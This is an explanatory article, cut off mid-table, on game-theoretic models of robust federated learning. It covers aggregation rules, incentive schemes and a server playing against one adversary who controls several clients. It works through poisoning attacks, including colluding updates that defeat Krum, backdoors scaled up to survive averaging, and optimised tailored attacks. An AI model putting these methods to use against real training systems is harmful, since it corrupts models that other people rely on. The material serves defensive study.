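# Robust federated learning as a game between a server and one adversary controlling several clients

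## Federated learning and the game theory it needs

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data to itself. A central computer, the server, sends the current model to the participants, or clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to work out how the model should change and sends back only that change. Researchers at Google named the method in 2016. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at WeBank.

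The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. Someone who takes over a few clients can send any updates they like. Robust federated learning is the study of how the server should combine updates when some are false. The problem resembles a game because the attacker may know how the server combines updates and plan accordingly. Some researchers model every client as a player with its own interests, while others model only two players, the server and a single adversary who directs all the compromised clients. Both approaches start from the same training round and the same few combining rules.

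### One training round

The round goes back to McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The server holds the model's weights, a long list of numbers w, and sends them to the clients (in practice to a random fraction of them). There are n clients in the round. Client i computes the gradient of the model's error on its own data, meaning the direction in which the error rises fastest, and returns it as a vector g_i, its update. The server turns the n updates into one with an aggregation rule, AGG, and takes a step the opposite way:

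w_new = w − η · AGG(g_1, …, g_n)

The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Then the next round begins. In FedSGD, the simplest version, AGG is an average weighted by how much data each client has. In FedAvg, each client takes several steps and returns the resulting weights, which the server averages. The difference rarely matters for what follows, so we use "update" for both kinds of vector. We also assume that all clients hold the same amount of data, which makes the average unweighted.

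McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that send corrupted updates but put them outside the scope of their work. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) assumes that f of the n clients are compromised, with f below n/2. The server knows only n and f, and has no clean data of its own to test updates against. The adversary knows the aggregation rule and all the honest updates, and can coordinate the compromised clients. Giving the adversary this advantage is common in the field. Real attackers probably know less, and a defence that withstands this adversary also withstands weaker ones.

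### One compromised client and a plain average

Suppose five clients train a model with a single weight, so that each update is one number. The four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1. The fifth client is compromised and sends x, so the server's average is (4.4 + x)/5. By sending x = −14.4, the adversary makes this average −2, and the server moves the weight in the wrong direction. The adversary can produce any other average U by sending 5U − 4.4.

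*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves the general result that if AGG is any weighted sum of the updates with fixed non-zero weights, one compromised client can make the result equal any vector. ("Byzantine", an old term from distributed computing, means behaving arbitrarily.) Giving the clients unequal weights therefore does not help. The adversary must know the sum of the honest updates to hit the target exactly, but can still ruin the average without it by sending an enormous update.

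### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server that ignored its clients and always used zero would be perfectly safe from them but would learn nothing. They studied two rules that keep most of the information.

The coordinate-wise median returns the median of the numbers at each position in the vectors. The coordinate-wise median of (1, 5), (2, 0) and (9, 4) is (2, 4), a vector that no client sent. In the five-client example, the median is 1.0 when x is −14.4, and it stays between 1.0 and 1.1 for every value of x.

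The trimmed mean also works position by position. It drops a fraction β of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. With β = 1/5, the server discards −14.4 and also 1.5, which came from an honest client, and the result is (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3, about 0.97.

Krum works on whole vectors and grew out of a simpler rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this simpler rule withstands one compromised client but not two. Suppose a sixth client, also compromised, joins the example. One of the two compromised clients sends −100, and the other sends −19.12, which is the average of all six numbers, including its own. The average minimises the total squared distance, so the server picks −19.12. The client that sent −100 had no chance of being selected, but it moved the average to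 the value its partner sent. This kind of cooperation is the main reason to model several compromised clients as one adversary.

Krum avoids this problem by ignoring distant vectors. For each update g_i, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and scores g_i by the sum of its squared distances to them. Krum returns the update with the lowest score. With five clients and f = 1, each score uses the two nearest updates. For the update 1.0 these are 1.1 and 0.8, which give a score of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The others score 0.10 or more, and −14.4 scores above 460, so Krum returns 1.0.

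Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if 2f + 2 < n and the honest updates do not scatter too much. The second condition requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be smaller than the length of that gradient divided by a factor. This factor is already about 4.2 for five clients and f = 1, and it grows in proportion to n when the adversary holds a fixed share of the clients. The proof also assumes that all honest updates are drawn from the same distribution.

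Suppose a subtler adversary has the compromised client send 0.75 instead, which looks much like an honest update. The honest update of 0.8 now has a very close neighbour, so its score falls to 0.0425 and Krum returns 0.8.

| Aggregation rule | Result when x = −14.4 | Result when x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.00 | 1.03 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.80 |

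The honest average is 1.10. Under the quiet attack, the plain average is closest to this value and Krum is furthest from it. The loud attack badly distorts the plain average but barely affects Krum. The server's best rule and the adversary's best attack therefore depend on each other.

Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, is now more popular in practice than Krum itself. People used the original version of Multi-Krum for years without a proof. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) say they give the first one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, though *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already analysed a slightly altered version that tolerates any f below n/2. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) offers Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and several newer rules in one software library, along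 with steps to run before the rule, such as clipping long updates or mixing each update with its nearest neighbours.

These extra steps are needed because of heterogeneity. Honest clients hold different data, so their updates differ too. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty for a moderate number of long-standing clients such as hospitals. An update may stand out because it is false, or because the hospital that sent it sees unusual patients. Mixing or clipping the updates first brings the honest ones closer together, so the rule discards fewer of them.

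### What the adversary wants

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveys many attacks, including some that aim to extract private data from the updates. Only two aims matter here, and both concern what the model does after training.

The first is to ruin the model's general accuracy or stop training from converging. Researchers call this untargeted poisoning, and the −14.4 above is a small example. A standard measure is the accuracy the finished model loses.

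The adversary's second aim is to plant a backdoor. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the adversary chose whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a particular sticker on it. The server can learn little from overall accuracy, since a good backdoor doesn't change it. The relevant measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the adversary's answer.

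Under plain averaging, the server multiplies each client's contribution by η/n, so a single client's backdoor has little effect. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) scales the backdoored contribution up by n/η before sending it, which cancels the server's scaling and can install the backdoor in a single round. Several compromised clients can also share the work. In one variant, each trains on a fragment of the trigger, and the adversary uses the whole trigger only to activate the backdoor.

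A rule that does well against one aim can do badly against the other. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. The figures below are for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on it averaged about 95% without an attack. The middle column averages over eight attacks on the updates, most of them untargeted. The last column covers seven attacks that involve the training data, six of them backdoors.

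| Aggregation rule | Accuracy under attacks on updates | Attack success rate, mostly backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |

Krum defends best against backdoors in this group, but its accuracy is slightly lower than the others'. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Krum and the trimmed mean are more accurate than the plain average, so the order in the middle column doesn't always hold. How unevenly the data is spread across clients matters more than the choice among these rules. When clients sent single gradients, the median's accuracy under attack fell from 91.9% with similar digits on each client to 52.3% with unevenly distributed digits.

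An adversary does not pick attacks at random, so an average over attacks is an odd measure of robustness. González and colleagues instead use the worst case. They record the best accuracy the model reached during training under each attack, then report the lowest of these figures. This assumes that the adversary picks the most harmful of the tested attacks, though an untested attack could still do more harm.

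### Zero-sum games and their value

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of moves for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player always gains exactly what the other loses, so one number per combination specifies both payoffs.

A guard protects two warehouses from a thief. The east warehouse holds goods worth 3 and the west warehouse holds goods worth 1. Each night, the guard chooses one to watch and, at the same time, the thief chooses one to try to rob. If they choose the same warehouse, the thief gets nothing. The table gives the guard's loss, which is also the thief's gain.

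| | Thief goes east | Thief goes west |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches east | 0 | 1 |
| Guard watches west | 3 | 0 |

A pure strategy is one definite move. A guard who always watches east loses 1 a night once the thief has noticed, and always watching west is worse. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because in each of the four cells either the guard or the thief would do better by switching.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves. Say the guard watches east with probability p. Robbing east then brings the thief 3(1 − p) on average, and robbing west brings p. The guard's worst case is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 3/4, and the expected loss is then 0.75 wherever the thief goes. The same calculation for the thief gives east with probability 1/4, which secures an expected 0.75 wherever the guard stands. (The thief mostly visits the poorer warehouse, because the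 guard is mostly at the richer one.)

These two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The expected payoff at this equilibrium, 0.75, is the value of the game.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has such a value. Write A for the table of losses, p for the mixed strategy of the player who wants the loss small and q for that of the player who wants it large. The expected loss is pᵀAq, each entry of the table multiplied by the probability that it occurs and then added up. The minimax theorem is the equation

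min over p of max over q of pᵀAq = max over q of min over p of pᵀAq

On the left, the minimising player fixes a mixed strategy first and the opponent then chooses the most harmful reply. On the right, the opponent goes first and the minimising player replies. Choosing second can never hurt, so the right side is at most the left in any game. The theorem is that the two sides are equal when both players may randomise. With pure strategies alone, the guard can hold the loss to 1, but the thief can guarantee only 0.

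The equation also gives the outcome when one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds optimally, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. The guard can announce "east with probability 3/4" and still lose only 0.75 a night on average. But the nightly draw must stay secret. If the thief learns where the guard is standing before setting out, randomising doesn't help and the guard again loses at least 1.

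The order of moves can matter when the payoffs are not zero-sum, and a player who commits first may do better than in the simultaneous game. It can also matter when there are infinitely many moves. For example, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed a zero-sum game that has no value, even with mixed strategies, in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. An update can be any vector of real numbers, so a game over updates needs either extra conditions or a finite list of attacks to guarantee that it has a value.

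The definition of Nash equilibrium applies unchanged to a game among n clients, each with its own payoff, even if their interests are not opposed. Such a game may have several equilibria that give the players quite different payoffs, and the minimax theorem does not help in choosing among them.

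## Games in which each client is a separate player

The simplest client-level games involve no attack. *Free-Rider Games for Federated Learning with Selfish Clients in NextG Wireless Networks* (Sagduyu, 2022) studies clients that receive the shared model whether or not they help to train it. Training uses energy, which is limited on a battery-powered radio sensor, so each client has an incentive to leave the training to the others.

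In Sagduyu's two-client example, the model sorts inputs into two classes. Its accuracy is 0.9 if both clients train it, 0.8 if one does, and 0.5, the same as random guessing, if neither does. Each client's payoff is this accuracy, minus a cost c if the client took part. The table gives the payoffs for c = 0.2, with client 1's first.

| | Client 2 trains | Client 2 free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 trains | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.8 |
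| Client 1 free-rides | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which one client trains and the other free-rides, and one mixed equilibrium. If the other client free-rides with probability p, a client expects 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p) from free-riding and 0.8p + 0.9(1 − p) − c from training. These are equal at p = 5(c − 0.1), which is 1/2 here. In the mixed equilibrium, each client expects 0.65, although both would get 0.7 if both trained.

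At c = 0.3, the formula gives p = 1, so nobody trains and each client gets 0.5. If the clients instead chose their probabilities to maximise their total payoff, each would free-ride a quarter of the time and get about 0.61 on average. The selfish payoff is about 18% lower, and Sagduyu found that the gap grows with the number of clients.

Later models give the clients finer choices. Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026) let each client adjust how much data it trains on each round, weighing the benefit of a better model against the burden of contributing data. In *DisC* (2026), each client picks a participation level between 0 and 1, and the server then schedules the clients with the highest equilibrium levels. The game has an equilibrium even though each client has infinitely many levels to choose from. The proof relies on each client's payoff being strictly concave in its own level, which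 gives the client a single best reply to the others.

### A separate game against each client

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Robust Federated Learning* (Tahanian, Amouei and colleagues, 2021) treats the problem of false updates as a mixed-strategy game between the server and each client. The client sends a good or a bad update, and the server accepts or ignores it. The server uses the equilibrium to calculate the probability that each client sends good updates, with the aim of detecting and discarding the bad ones.

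An inspection game, the standard model of an inspector and someone who may cheat, shows how such an equilibrium works. The payoffs below are illustrative and do not come from Tahanian and colleagues. All four letters stand for positive numbers.

| | Server accepts | Server ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Client sends a good update | client 0, server b | client 0, server 0 |
| Client sends a bad update | client a, server −h | client −s, server 0 |

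The server gains b from a good update and loses h if it accepts a bad one. The client gains a if the server accepts a bad update and loses s, perhaps its good standing, if the server ignores it. No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the server always accepts updates, the client sends bad ones, and the server then does better to ignore them. But if the client expects to be ignored, it sends good updates, which the server would rather accept.

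Let q be the probability that the client sends a good update. Accepting brings the server qb − (1 − q)h on average and ignoring brings 0. The server is indifferent when

q = h/(b + h)

Now let r be the probability that the server accepts. A bad update brings the client ra − (1 − r)s and a good one brings 0, so the client is indifferent when

r = s/(a + s)

With b = 1, h = 4, a = 3 and s = 1, the client sends good updates 80% of the time, and the server accepts only 25% of all updates. The server's expected payoff is 0, the same as if it ignored every client.

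At equilibrium, each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. A harsher penalty s therefore lets the server accept more often but doesn't make the client more honest, and q stays at 0.8.

This makes q a poor measure of reliability on its own. If the server has the same stakes with every client, q is 0.8 for all of them, which doesn't help identify the bad ones. The server also needs evidence about each client. It could start with a belief of 0.8 and revise it with Bayes' rule. Suppose a test flags 80% of bad updates and 5% of good ones. An unflagged update is then good with probability 0.76/(0.76 + 0.04) = 0.95, and a flagged one with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2. Accepting is worthwhile only above 0.8, so the server accepts the unflagged update and ignores the flagged one. If it carries these beliefs into later rounds, it builds a separate estimate for each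 client.

Such estimates work well for a faulty device that keeps sending bad updates, but a client that knows about the rating can behave well until its rating is high and then attack.

In 2021, Tahanian and colleagues reported that their algorithm converged within 30 iterations and detected every bad client in all the scenarios they investigated. They also reported that its accuracy was at least 15.8% higher than that of the best existing methods when bad clients used flipping, which usually means training on deliberately wrong labels, and at least 2.3% higher when bad clients sent noisy updates. Neither kind of client adapts its updates to the server's rule, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the algorithm can detect tailored attacks. The methods in the comparison are also now at least five years old.

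### Paying for good updates

The inspection game does not explain why clients would behave differently from one another. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) gives each client a hidden type, benevolent or malicious. The server knows what fraction of the clients is malicious but not which ones. This is a Bayesian game, in which players have private information and act on probabilities about what they cannot see.

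The server holds 200 clean examples of its own, which the usual setting in robust federated learning does not allow. It measures each returned model's error on them. If the error is below a threshold, the server pays the client R = 10 and includes the model in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model. Taking part costs the client C = 2 either way.

Suppose an honest model passes with probability P_h and a poisoned one with probability P_m. The expected payoffs are

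honest: 10·P_h − 2  poisoned: 10·P_m − 2

An honest client gains by taking part if P_h is above C/R = 0.2, a condition called individual rationality. Commey and colleagues argue that honest models nearly always pass and poisoned ones almost never do, so the payoff is close to 8 for honest training and −2 for poisoning. Poisoning is then worse than either honest training or staying away, whatever the other clients do. Commey and colleagues call this property incentive compatibility.

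The argument works because a malicious client in this game cares only about money. If it also gains B whenever a poisoned model passes, its payoff from poisoning becomes P_m(10 + B) − 2. When honest models always pass and 5% of poisoned ones do, poisoning is the better choice once B exceeds 190. A saboteur or a business rival might well value a successful attack that highly.

Commey and colleagues tested the mechanism with 100 clients holding unevenly distributed data. The malicious clients relabelled every class as the next one, so that a 3 became a 4. The table gives the final accuracy on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

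| Method | MNIST, 30% malicious | MNIST, 50% malicious | FashionMNIST, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.3% | 43.5% | 35.4% |
| Krum | 85.3% | 81.6% | 0.3% |
| Payment mechanism | 97.0% | 96.7% | 80.7% |

Krum's 0.3% accuracy is far below the 10% that guessing would give, probably because Krum selected a poisoned model that had learned the shifted labels well. Krum's guarantee does not cover this case, since it requires fewer than half the clients to be compromised.

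The malicious clients in these experiments kept poisoning their models no matter how little they earned, so the experiments do not test whether payments change clients' behaviour. They do show that a filter using 200 clean examples can remove crude label flipping. A backdoored model that does well on ordinary examples could pass the same filter, and Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

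The threshold of 2.5 also allows free-riding. If the error measure is cross-entropy, as is usual for classifiers, a model that gives all ten classes equal probability scores about 2.3 and passes. Once training is under way, a client could also return the model it received, unchanged, and collect the payment. If it avoids the cost of training, it earns 10 instead of the 8 an honest client earns. The game doesn't include this option, because both of its actions cost 2.

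### Charging for exaggerated updates

A client with genuine data may still want to distort its update. For example, a hospital with unusual patients would like the shared model to fit those patients best. Under plain averaging, the hospital can pull the model three times as far in its favour by sending three times its true gradient. If every client reasons this way, the updates grow without limit and there is no equilibrium.

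The server can prevent this by charging for large updates. As an illustration, take a model with a single weight and a client whose true update is g. If the client sends m and the learning rate η is small, its report lowers its own error by about (η/n)·g·m. Measure both this benefit and money in units of η/n, and let the server charge m²/2. The client's payoff from its report is then

g·m − m²/2

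which is largest at m = g. A client whose true update is 1.5 gets 1.125 by sending 1.5 and nothing by sending 3. The best report does not depend on what the others send, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, and it is a Nash equilibrium for every client to report truthfully. The same calculation works for vectors, with the squared length of the update in place of m².

The server can return the money it collects by giving each client a refund equal to the average of the other clients' charges. The refunds add up to the total collected, and no client can change its own refund by changing its report.

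In the earlier example, where the honest updates are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, the client with the largest update pays 0.65 after its refund, and the client with the smallest receives 0.42. A hospital with unusual patients would pay the others and might prefer to leave. The scheme also relies on every client valuing accuracy at the rate the server assumed. A client that values it twice as much gains most by sending twice its true update.

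### Gaming the score

Any payment depends on something the server can measure, and clients can try to improve that measurement instead of the model. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) models a group of organisations that train together over many rounds. Each one decides whether to take part, how much effort to make and what update to report. Its payoff is its total rewards minus its costs, including penalties, with later rounds counting for less. The server sets the rules for evaluation, disclosure, rewards and audits.

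Kim and colleagues separate the score the server sees, M, from the model's true usefulness, W, which they call welfare. A client games the score if its change of behaviour raises M without raising W. A hospital could do this by training for a public benchmark while the model gets worse for rare diseases. To measure how much room a set of rules leaves for gaming, they look for the single client's change with the highest value of

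(rise in M) / (rise in W + ε)

A fall counts as zero, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. A change that raises the score without raising welfare therefore gets a very high value.

The Price of Gaming is the share of welfare lost when clients reach an equilibrium in which gaming is possible. If honest behaviour gives a welfare of 0.90 and the gaming equilibrium gives 0.72, the Price of Gaming is 20%.

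Penalties can make gaming worse for a client than honest behaviour. In a simplified version of the game, a client's payoff is V − αD, where V is its payoff before penalties, D is its expected rate of detected violations and α is the size of the penalty. Suppose gaming gives V = 5 and D = 0.5, while honest behaviour gives V = 3 and D = 0.1, since audits sometimes raise false alarms. Honest behaviour is better once α exceeds (5 − 3)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 5. If both led to the same rate of detected violations, no penalty could make honest behaviour better.

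Too high a penalty can also deter useful cooperation between clients, such as pooling audits, because an audit may wrongly flag it as cheating. If cooperation is worth an extra 1.2 to a client and raises its D by 0.2, the client stops cooperating once the penalty α exceeds 6. Any α between 5 and 6 then deters gaming and keeps the cooperation.

Kim and colleagues state that the penalty needed to stop gaming is never higher than the one at which all useful cooperation ends, but their assumptions do not guarantee this. If cooperation raises D by 0.3 instead, clients stop cooperating at a penalty of 4, while gaming still benefits them at penalties up to 5. No penalty then stops gaming and preserves cooperation, so the server has to improve its audits to distinguish cooperation from cheating.

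### Several clients under one owner

These games suit settings in which each client has its own gains and losses. A phone may skip training to save its battery, and a hospital may exaggerate its update to get a model that fits its patients. Payments and penalties can change such behaviour because they affect the client that makes the decision.

This is no longer true when one party directs several clients, since the owner can let one client lose if another gains more. In the earlier attack on the simpler version of Krum, the client that sent −100 could never be selected. As a separate player in the inspection game, it would gain nothing and lose s for each failed attempt. An owner may find this loss worth accepting, because the −100 update caused the server to select the partner's −19.12.

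The refunds in the charging scheme also fail when one owner controls several clients. Part of what one client pays is refunded to the owner's other clients, so the owner loses less by exaggerating than the server intended.

Kim and colleagues consider groups of clients that change their behaviour together, including harmful collusion, and measure how much welfare such a change adds or destroys. But they derive the penalty that stops gaming only for one client acting alone, and they count a joint change as rational only if it leaves no member of the group worse off. An adversary has no reason to respect that condition. Most of the other models consider only changes by a single client, so they can miss two changes that are useless separately but harmful together.

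## One adversary controlling several clients: players, moves and payoffs

The game has two players, the server and one adversary who controls several clients. *Mixed Nash for Robust Federated Learning* (Xie, Pethick and colleagues, 2024) takes a game-theoretic approach of this kind to protect the server from an adversary who adapts the attack to the server's defences. Honest clients are not players because they follow their instructions whatever happens. Their updates are part of the setting.

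### Moves and order of play

The game lasts one training round. The server has a pool of aggregation rules, AGG_1 to AGG_M, and its move is to pick one. The adversary's move is a whole list of updates, B = (b_1, …, b_f), one for each compromised client. If the server picks rule m, the combined update is

U(m, B) = AGG_m(b_1, …, b_f, g_{f+1}, …, g_n)

where g_{f+1} to g_n are the honest updates. The payoff is the damage D(m, B), a number that the adversary wants to be large and the server wants to be small.

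In a small example, seven clients train a model with a single weight. Four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. An adversary controls the other three, which would otherwise each send 1.0. If the server takes the median and all three send −10 instead, the median falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Any number below 0.8 would have the same effect, so the attack need not look extreme.

In *MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022), the server draws its aggregation rule from a pool only after the updates arrive. The two moves still count as simultaneous, because the adversary fixes B without seeing the draw and the draw does not depend on B. A server could instead choose a rule based on the updates, but that procedure also turns n updates into one, so it is itself an aggregation rule and can go into the pool.

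### Three measures of damage

One measure is the squared distance between the combined update and the average of the honest ones. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a definition of robustness built on this distance. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every group S of n − f updates,

‖AGG(g_1, …, g_n) − average of S‖² ≤ κ · (mean squared distance of the updates in S from their average)

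The condition covers every such group because the server does not know which one is honest. The right-hand side grows with the spread of the updates because a false update is easier to hide among scattered ones. In the seven-client example, the attack causes a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, and the honest updates have a spread of 0.025, so κ must be at least 0.04/0.025 = 1.6 to cover this case.

Another measure is whether the combined update points broadly opposite to the true gradient. If it does, their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is negative. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues require this inner product to be positive on average, and they also limit the size of the combined update.

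The server's ultimate objective is low model error on new data. To compare this with the other two measures, suppose the honest clients' average loss is x²/2 when the weight is a distance x from its best value, so the gradient is x. Let x be 1, which makes the loss before the step 0.5, and let the learning rate be 0.5. In each damage column, a higher number is worse for the server.

| Combined update | Squared deviation from 1.0 | Inner product with 1.0, sign reversed | Loss after the step |
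|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (honest average) | 0 | −1.0 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.8 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | −1.2 | 0.08 |
| −0.2 | 1.44 | 0.2 | 0.605 |
| 5.0 | 16 | −5.0 | 1.125 |

The updates 0.8 and 1.2 are equally bad when measured by deviation, but 1.2 reduces the loss more than the honest average does. Measured by inner product, 5.0 is the best update in the table, even though it overshoots so far that the loss more than doubles. A criterion based on direction therefore also needs a limit on size.

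No player can compute loss properly, although it seems the natural choice of payoff. *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) starts from the ideal measure, the largest error that the updated model makes on any possible input. The participants can't compute this because they would have to run the model on every input, and they don't know what all the inputs are. Existing defences therefore use substitutes. Some measure how far an update lies from a reference point. Others test how the model behaves with the update included, for example by comparing its error rate with and without it. Raynal and Troncoso argue that distance is a poor indicator of malice, and the rows for 0.8 and 1.2 show how it can be misleading even about harm. Loss at the end of training is even harder to use as a payoff, because it depends on both players'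 moves in every round.

A high loss may also have nothing to do with the attack. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) studies how to combine reports from experts, some of whom lie. If none of the experts knows anything, every rule does badly, so the worst-case loss can't distinguish good rules from bad ones. The paper instead measures how much greater a rule's loss is than that of an aggregator who knows the truthful reports and how the experts got their information. In federated learning, the equivalent would be the server's loss minus the loss it would have had by averaging only the honest updates. When the honest updates are fixed, this subtracts the same amount from every outcome, so both players' best moves stay the same. The subtraction matters when comparing rules across many possible datasets.

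### When the game is zero-sum

The game is zero-sum if both players care only about the damage D. If both players prefer one outcome to another, the game is not zero-sum. This never happens in untargeted poisoning as long as both players measure damage the same way.

The game is usually not zero-sum when the adversary wants to plant a backdoor, because both players want the model to do well on its main task. In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2023), the backdoor adversary minimises a weighted sum of the model's loss on its main task and its loss on the backdoor task. Suppose the two weights are equal. One model has a main loss of 0.2 and a backdoor loss of 0.1, and another has losses of 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted sums are 0.15 and 0.5, so the adversary prefers the first model, since a backdoor is of little use in a model that nobody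 would deploy. The server also prefers the first model, because its main loss is lower.

A backdoor game can be made zero-sum by leaving the main task out of the payoff. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) gives the two players payoffs J and −J, where J is the sum over clients of how strongly each is poisoned times the weight the server gives its update. This version makes sense only if all the server's available moves produce a useful model, because otherwise the server could do perfectly well by ignoring every client and learning nothing.

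Suppose attacking has a cost c(B), so the adversary receives D − c(B) while the server still receives −D. The payoffs no longer sum to zero, but adding c(B) to the server's payoff makes the game zero-sum. This does not change which move is best for the server, because its moves do not affect c(B). The two games therefore have the same Nash equilibria when the players move simultaneously. If the server commits first, it may be able to deter a high-cost attack, and then it matters that the adversary's cost is not really the server's gain.

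### What each side knows

An informed adversary in *MixTailor* knows all the honest updates and may know every rule in the pool. The server uses a secure source of randomness to draw a rule, and only the result of that draw is hidden from the adversary. The adversary that Ergisi and colleagues assume also knows which rule the server uses, and this is its only advantage. If the pool contains only one rule, the two adversaries are the same.

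The server sees n updates but can't tell which are honest, so it can't calculate the average of the honest ones. It therefore can't calculate the damage an attack would do under any rule, whereas an informed adversary who knows the pool of rules could do so for every rule and any attack it is considering. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues note that the server's position departs from the usual setting of game theory, in which players know their payoffs. To play the game, the server has to estimate its payoffs, and RobustTailor, the defence by Xie and colleagues, does this by simulation.

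The server does have an upper bound, f, on the number of compromised clients, and n is assumed to be at least 2f + 1. The seven-client example meets this condition exactly. If a fourth compromised client joined and all four sent −10, the median of the eight numbers would be halfway between −10 and 0.8, which is −4.6. The adversary could then move the median as far as it liked. No other rule can prevent this kind of failure in general, because if the four compromised clients sent −0.8, −0.9, −1.1 and −1.2, the server could not tell from the updates which half was honest.

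The bound on the number of compromised clients also has to be right. Suppose the server assumes that at most two of the seven clients are compromised, and uses a trimmed mean that drops the two largest and two smallest numbers. If three clients send −10, one −10 remains after trimming, and the result is (−10 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3, about −2.8. Dropping three from each side gives 0.8. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule designed for too few compromised clients can have an unlimited error.

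### The tailored attack as an optimisation

A tailored attack is the adversary's best reply to a rule it knows. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues write it as a problem over all f updates at once. Let g be the combined update that the server would get if every client told the truth. The adversary solves

maximise λ over b_1, …, b_f and λ
subject to AGG(b_1, …, b_f, g_{f+1}, …, g_n) = −λg

A positive λ means that the server steps in exactly the wrong direction, and a larger λ means a longer step.

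Whether the adversary can achieve this depends on the honest updates. In the seven-client example, g is 1.0 and the median can't go below 0.8, so the largest possible λ is −0.8. The attack can slow training but not reverse it. Suppose instead that the honest clients send −0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the three compromised clients would truthfully send 0.3. The honest average and the median are then both 0.3. If the compromised clients send values below −0.3 instead, the median falls to −0.3, which gives λ = 1, a full reversal. The number of compromised clients is the same in both cases, but in the second the honest updates are more scattered and one of them is already negative.

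Requiring an exact reversal is a strict constraint when the model has many weights. If g is (1, 0), a combined update of (−0.1, 0.9) violates the constraint, yet its inner product with g is negative and a small step along it makes the model worse. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues say that the attack is not necessarily optimal, though it defeats several known rules.

They also give a simpler version in which all the compromised clients send the same vector. This leaves far fewer numbers to choose, and they describe the resulting attack as nearly optimal. It can still miss attacks that require the clients to send different updates, like the −100 and −19.12 that defeated the simpler version of Krum. If those two clients had to send the same number, the rule's output could never fall below 0.8, the lowest honest update in that example. Two identical low updates pull the overall average down, but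 the honest updates stay closer to that average, so the rule still picks an honest one.

An adversary with partial knowledge sees only some of the honest updates. In *MixTailor*, it replaces each update it can't see with the average of those it knows, including the truthful updates its own clients would have sent. Suppose that in the seven-client example it sees 1.1 and 1.2 but not 0.8 and 0.9. The five updates it knows average 1.06, so it expects the median to be 1.06 whether or not its clients send three low updates, and it wrongly concludes that a low attack is useless.

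How much this ignorance matters depends on the aggregation rule. An adversary could send −10 against the median without knowing anything and still get the full effect, but it has to know roughly where the honest updates lie to fool Krum.

### The same three clients as separate players

Now suppose the server has settled on the median and the three compromised clients decide independently whether to send 1.0 or −10. Damage is the distance the median moves. Each client's payoff is the full damage, minus 0.02 if that client attacks. The last column gives the payoff of a single adversary controlling all three clients, which is the damage minus 0.02 for each client that attacks.

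| Clients attacking | Median | Damage | Each attacker gets | Each truthful client gets | Single adversary gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | | 0.14 |

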